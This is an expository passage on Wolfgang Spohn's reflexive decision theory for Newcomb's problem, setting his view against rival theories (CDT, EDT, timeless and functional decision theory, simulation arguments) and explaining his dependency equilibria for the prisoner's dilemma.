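| Conditions on the act | EDT | One box |
| Sets the act | CDT | Two boxes |
| Sets the decision rule | Updateless CDT | One box |

Spohn's decision occupies nearly the same place in the graph as the decision rule, and setting it likewise leads to one-boxing by ordinary causation. On this scheme his calculation for decisions is causal, though not standard CDT. But a decision rule covers every observation the agent might make, while Spohn's decision is a single event at a particular time. The difference would show if both boxes were transparent. Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing even to an agent who can see the million, because it evaluates the whole rule without taking that observation into account.

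MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's proposal and a variant of functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks how she would like every instance of her decision procedure to behave. In this variant the agent sets her act, takes her observations into account, and treats the act as *logically* affecting her decision rule. The comparison fits the basic model, where the arrow from the act to the prediction does not represent physical causation, but not the reflexive model, where all the arrows are physical.

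### More than one decision

Spohn leaves his general theory incomplete. An agent who expects to make further decisions later, perhaps with different beliefs and desires, needs a rule for taking those decisions into account now. The rule would have to work backward from the last decision, but in 2012 Spohn wrote of its exact form, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows." He pursued the question in the research project *Reflexive Rationality* (2011–2016), and in *Reflective choice* (2025) he proposed a new decision rule for decision situations that change.

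The gap does not affect Spohn's treatment of the single Newcomb game. His model of it contains one decision and one act, so removing the decision leaves no later decisions to plan for, and maximizing expected utility is enough. In the hundred-day game that first troubled him, however, the agent needs the missing rule unless she settles all hundred days in a single decision, which his definitions allow.

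## Whether the decision can come before the prediction

In Spohn's graph an arrow runs from the decision to the prediction, so the agent has to decide before the predictor makes the prediction. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but nobody asks for one in Newcomb's problem. As philosophers usually tell the story, the agent hears the rules after the predictor has filled the boxes, and only then starts to think about what to do. A decision made then is too late to influence the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

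### A commitment that the agent discovers

Spohn raises this objection himself and replies that the story is misleading. Even if the agent starts deliberating only in front of the boxes, it doesn't follow that she decides only then. He suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. The predictor can detect the commitment beforehand by observing how consistently rational she is, and can tell a real commitment from an apparent one.

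Spohn admits that a commitment on a matter one has never considered sounds strange. He says this may be "the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem, though he insists it is the only one. To make the idea less strange, he compares such commitments with beliefs. Most people believe that no polar bears live in Africa, although few have ever considered the question, and they would have given the same answer years ago. He adds that people who reflect on what to do often find they had already made up their minds.

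The comparison supports less than Spohn needs. Someone who has never considered whether polar bears live in Africa is disposed to answer correctly when asked, and someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem may be disposed to take one box once she hears the rules. But Spohn's treatment of the toxin puzzle relies on a stronger sense of "decided," in which the agent refuses to consider reopening the question. A person who knows nothing about the boxes can hardly have a firm intention about them, and when she deliberates in front of them, she treats the question as open.

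Spohn could fall back on the weaker disposition, since the predictor only needs something in the agent that settles what she will do. This would explain the predictor's success, but it would weaken the argument for one-boxing as advice. The higher expected value of deciding to take one box can guide an agent who is still choosing between the two decisions. If she is only finding out which commitment she has had for years, she can use it only to judge which commitment would have been good to have.

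### Time to reconsider

Neal describes a version of the problem with two rooms. The predictor examines the agent in the first room and then fills the boxes. The agent then has ample time to think in the second room. Neal considers this time essential, because thinking done before the prediction might influence it, and then CDT and EDT might no longer disagree. The agent may have thought about the problem before the examination, but Neal takes it as common sense that she is free to think again and reach a different conclusion. He objects that Spohn's account seems to contradict this.

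Spohn's own career illustrates Neal's point. A predictor who examined him in 1980 would have found a convinced two-boxer who had written a dissertation on the subject, yet by 2003 he was defending one-boxing. If he had really been a one-boxer all along, his consistent behavior would have misled the predictor.

Another way to place the decision before the prediction is to have the predictor act only moments before the agent chooses. Neal discusses a 2013 proposal by the philosopher Peter Slezak for a predictor who uses brain recordings to detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the agent becomes aware of it. Such a predictor would respond to the decision itself, as Spohn's graph requires. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice, and the proposal removes the period of thought that makes the problem hard.

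Spohn's graph fits best when the agent has read about Newcomb's problem and made up her mind before the examination. Even then, one might object that her earlier decision binds her no more than a friend's advice would, because she still has to choose whether to carry it out once she is in front of the boxes. People who resolve to wash the dishes tomorrow often don't. She wouldn't even need to be weak-willed to drop her plan, because the prediction would already have been made and, according to CDT, she should take the extra $1,000.

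One reply is that people do carry out unpleasant plans because they made them, as when an exhausted cyclist who set out to ride 100 miles rests and then rides on. A skeptic will say that the cyclist made the real decision during the rest. Another reply is that a computer program can store a decision and later act on it without recalculating, so early commitment is possible in principle. A third is that although people sometimes fail to keep their commitments, they also fail to follow every other rule of decision.

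Another reply is that, if the objection is right, the toxin puzzle describes an impossible situation. A scanner can reliably detect at midnight what someone will do at noon only if something at midnight already settles it. If every decision stays open until the moment of action, the scanner cannot exist.

These replies make it plausible that early decisions can be effective, but they don't show that keeping to one is rational when the agent would gain by dropping it. Spohn deals with this partly by definition, since on his account an agent who expects to reconsider has not decided.

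### Decisions as extended processes

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) agree with Spohn's advice but find it artificial to place the whole decision before the prediction. Their "friendly amendment" treats the decision as a process that begins when the predictor interviews the agent and ends when she takes one box or two. Spohn's common cause becomes the first stage of this process. The agent may change her mind several times, but the decision remains a single process because a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices have to cohere over time.

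Viger and colleagues compare the process to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, so the follow-through can't affect its flight. But a golfer with a sore shoulder who plans to stop swinging right after impact will hit bad shots, because she can't make a good first half of the swing without the second. Likewise, an agent who is going to take both boxes at the last moment will show signs of it in the interview. This is true even of someone who sincerely convinces herself that she will take one box and then reasons that she can now safely take both. Viger and colleagues accept two-boxing only where this connection between the interview and the choice is missing. If the agent falls ill and a friend whom the predictor never examined plays in her place, the friend should take both boxes.

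Unlike a golfer in mid-swing, the agent in Neal's second room has plenty of time to reconsider. If she can change her mind several times, the first stage of her decision does not settle the outcome unless some deeper fact about her does. Viger and colleagues accept that she may know nothing about the signs the predictor reads. They also allow for a prediction made in the remote past, in which case only the very end of the causal chain consists of her mental states. The common cause then lies outside her decision and resembles the unknown factor in Eells's graph, for which Spohn recommends two-boxing. The amendment makes it more believable that the decision starts early, but it weakens the reason for treating the common cause as something the agent decides.

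Neal also criticizes the game show that Viger and colleagues use to introduce the problem. Their predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, asks a philosophy graduate student only whether she studies philosophy. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that she could have worked out in advance that it would be empty, since she knew what the predictor had asked and how philosophy students tend to choose. Someone who knows that the opaque box is empty should take both, so the story doesn't count against two-boxing.

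### One-boxing without an early decision

Unlike Spohn's, other arguments for one-boxing let the agent decide after the boxes are full. Poellinger (2012), in *Concrete Causation*, objects that Spohn adds to Nozick's story an agent whose inclinations are fixed in advance, so that she discovers her decision rather than making it. He also sees a threat of infinite regress. Spohn's decision variable includes the agent's own picture of the problem, which is the reduced graph with its arrow from act to prediction. If that arrow stands for a common cause, and the common cause is again the agent's decision, the explanation seems never to end. Spohn can answer that the arrow stands for the decision the agent is making now. The larger graph shows that decision and the reduced graph leaves it out, so he doesn't need a second common cause.

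In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) replies to Spohn with an alternative that connects the act directly to the prediction by a non-causal link, which he calls an *epistemic contour*. This is a one-to-one relation that carries information in both directions, like the relation between "lightning" and "electrical discharge in the atmosphere." When the agent sets her act, truncation deletes the arrow from her decision to the act but leaves the contour in place. Setting the act to one-boxing therefore fixes the prediction as one-boxing and yields $1,000,000, while setting it to two-boxing yields $1,000. It doesn't matter how often she changes her mind, because the prediction is tied to her final act.

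Poellinger's contour removes the need for an early decision, but a two-boxer has little reason to accept it. The prediction and the act are separate events that can fail to match, unlike lightning and electrical discharge, which are one event under two descriptions. A one-to-one relation also rules out a predictor who is right only 95 percent of the time. Poellinger concedes that his diagram is not defensible as physics and defends it as a model of how people think about prediction.

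Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of functional decision theory, is closer to Spohn's proposal. It adds a variable for the result of the calculation the agent uses to choose. A predictor who works out what she will do in effect carries out the same calculation, so a different result would change both the prediction and the act. Yudkowsky described the theory in 2010, and Spohn's 2003 article had anticipated part of its structure. In both theories, a new variable is placed upstream of act and prediction and set independently of its own causes, and the agent chooses the value with the highest expected utility.

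Spohn's theory and TDT differ in what the variable stands for. In Spohn's theory, it stands for a decision that happens at a particular time and influences the prediction by ordinary causation. In TDT, it stands for the result of a calculation, which has no date, just as 7 + 5 did not become 12 on a particular day. An agent who follows TDT can therefore start thinking after the boxes are filled and still treat the prediction as depending on her reasoning. But TDT has to explain what would be true if a calculation had a different result from its actual one, and ordinary causation does not answer that question.

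Another approach keeps CDT as it is and changes what the agent believes about her situation. Neal thinks a predictor could be right 99.99 percent of the time only by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail, because a choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is also conscious and cannot tell that it is a simulation. The agent should then take seriously that she may be the simulation, in which case the real boxes are still empty and her choice will determine what goes into the opaque one.

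Suppose she thinks that either possibility is equally likely, and that even as a simulation she would want the real person to get the money. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is not. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

At these stakes, one-boxing is better as long as she gives more than one chance in 1,001 to being the simulation.

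Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the simulation argument to less accurate predictors. A predictor who is right 75 percent of the time might toss a coin, fill the box at random on heads, and simulate the agent on tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being the simulation, but CDT recommends one-boxing either way. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with the approaches of Spohn and Yudkowsky, in which a single choice influences both the prediction and the act. In the simulation argument, an agent influences only one of the two.

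In this argument the decision does come before the prediction, since the simulated agent deliberates before the predictor fills the boxes. But the argument changes the problem, because the agent no longer knows that the boxes have already been filled, and Neal grants that one might reject the case for that reason. The argument also depends on how the predictor works. Neal recommends two-boxing against a predictor who only sorts people into categories, because such a predictor simulates nobody. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with an accurate prediction even without a literal simulation, which is a much more controversial view of what an agent could be.

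### Two players

Spohn developed his treatment of Newcomb's problem partly in order to defend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when two players meet only once. Spohn uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets 1 more by defecting, and the same holds for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination in which neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. Spohn's *dependency equilibrium* drops the assumption that the other player's strategy stays fixed. It is a joint probability distribution p over the players' acts in which every act that a player might actually choose has the highest expected utility *given that act*. For Ann, this means that if p(*a*) > 0, then for every alternative act *a′*,

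the sum of p(*b* | *a*) × u(*a*, *b*) over Bob's acts *b* ≥ the sum of p(*b* | *a′*) × u(*a′*, *b*) over Bob's acts *b*,

where u is Ann's utility. The same condition applies to Bob.

If both players are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero and the probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of distributions that give every combination of actions some probability and approach certain cooperation, and he requires the inequality to hold in the limit. Suppose both cooperate with probability 0.9898, both defect with probability 0.01, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.0001. If Ann cooperates, Bob almost certainly does too, and her expected payoff is about 2. If she defects, Bob defects with probability of about 0.99, and her expected payoff is about 1.02. As the probabilities of the other outcomes shrink in the same pattern,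 these values approach 2 and 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. Spohn's concept therefore allows cooperation but doesn't require it, although no dependency equilibrium of this game is better for either player than mutual cooperation. The cooperative equilibrium depends on Ann's belief that Bob would almost certainly defect if she did, and the payoffs don't justify that belief.

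The players choose separately, so neither act can cause the other. Spohn explains the correlation in Newcomb's problem by a single agent's decision. With two agents, he must also assume that something earlier connected their decisions. In a manuscript on dependency equilibria, Spohn, Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus suggest that the players' states of mind influenced each other before they chose. The two prisoners in the original prisoner's dilemma story, for example, had a long criminal career together and plenty of time to form connected beliefs, which they need not give up when the police put them in separate cells.

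A shared past can explain why two people tend to act alike, but so can a shared gene, and Spohn would accept that someone with the smoking gene may smoke. Earlier contact justifies cooperation in the same way as one-boxing only if it connects the players' decisions, not just their characters. If Ann is still undecided in her cell, her decision can no longer influence Bob's, so the difficulty about early decisions returns for both players. Spohn says that each is free to break the connection and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. But if Ann can break it without affecting Bob, a causal decision theorist will advise her to do so.

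Spohn has continued this work in the University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory* project, which also examines how an agent should decide *when* to decide, and whether this can make it rational to commit early. Dependency equilibria are hard to find because doing so means solving quadratic equations for two players and equations of higher degree for more. Irem Portakal, an associate of the project, and Daniel Windisch studied them in *Dependency equilibria: Boundary cases and their real algebraic geometry* (2024), using real algebraic geometry, the theory of the real solutions of such equations. In their manuscript, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus extend the definition to any finite number of players and describe learning processes that can lead players to such an equilibrium. They write that dependency equilibria build on EDT as Nash equilibria build on CDT, but maintain that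 a causal story about the players' shared past can still underlie them.
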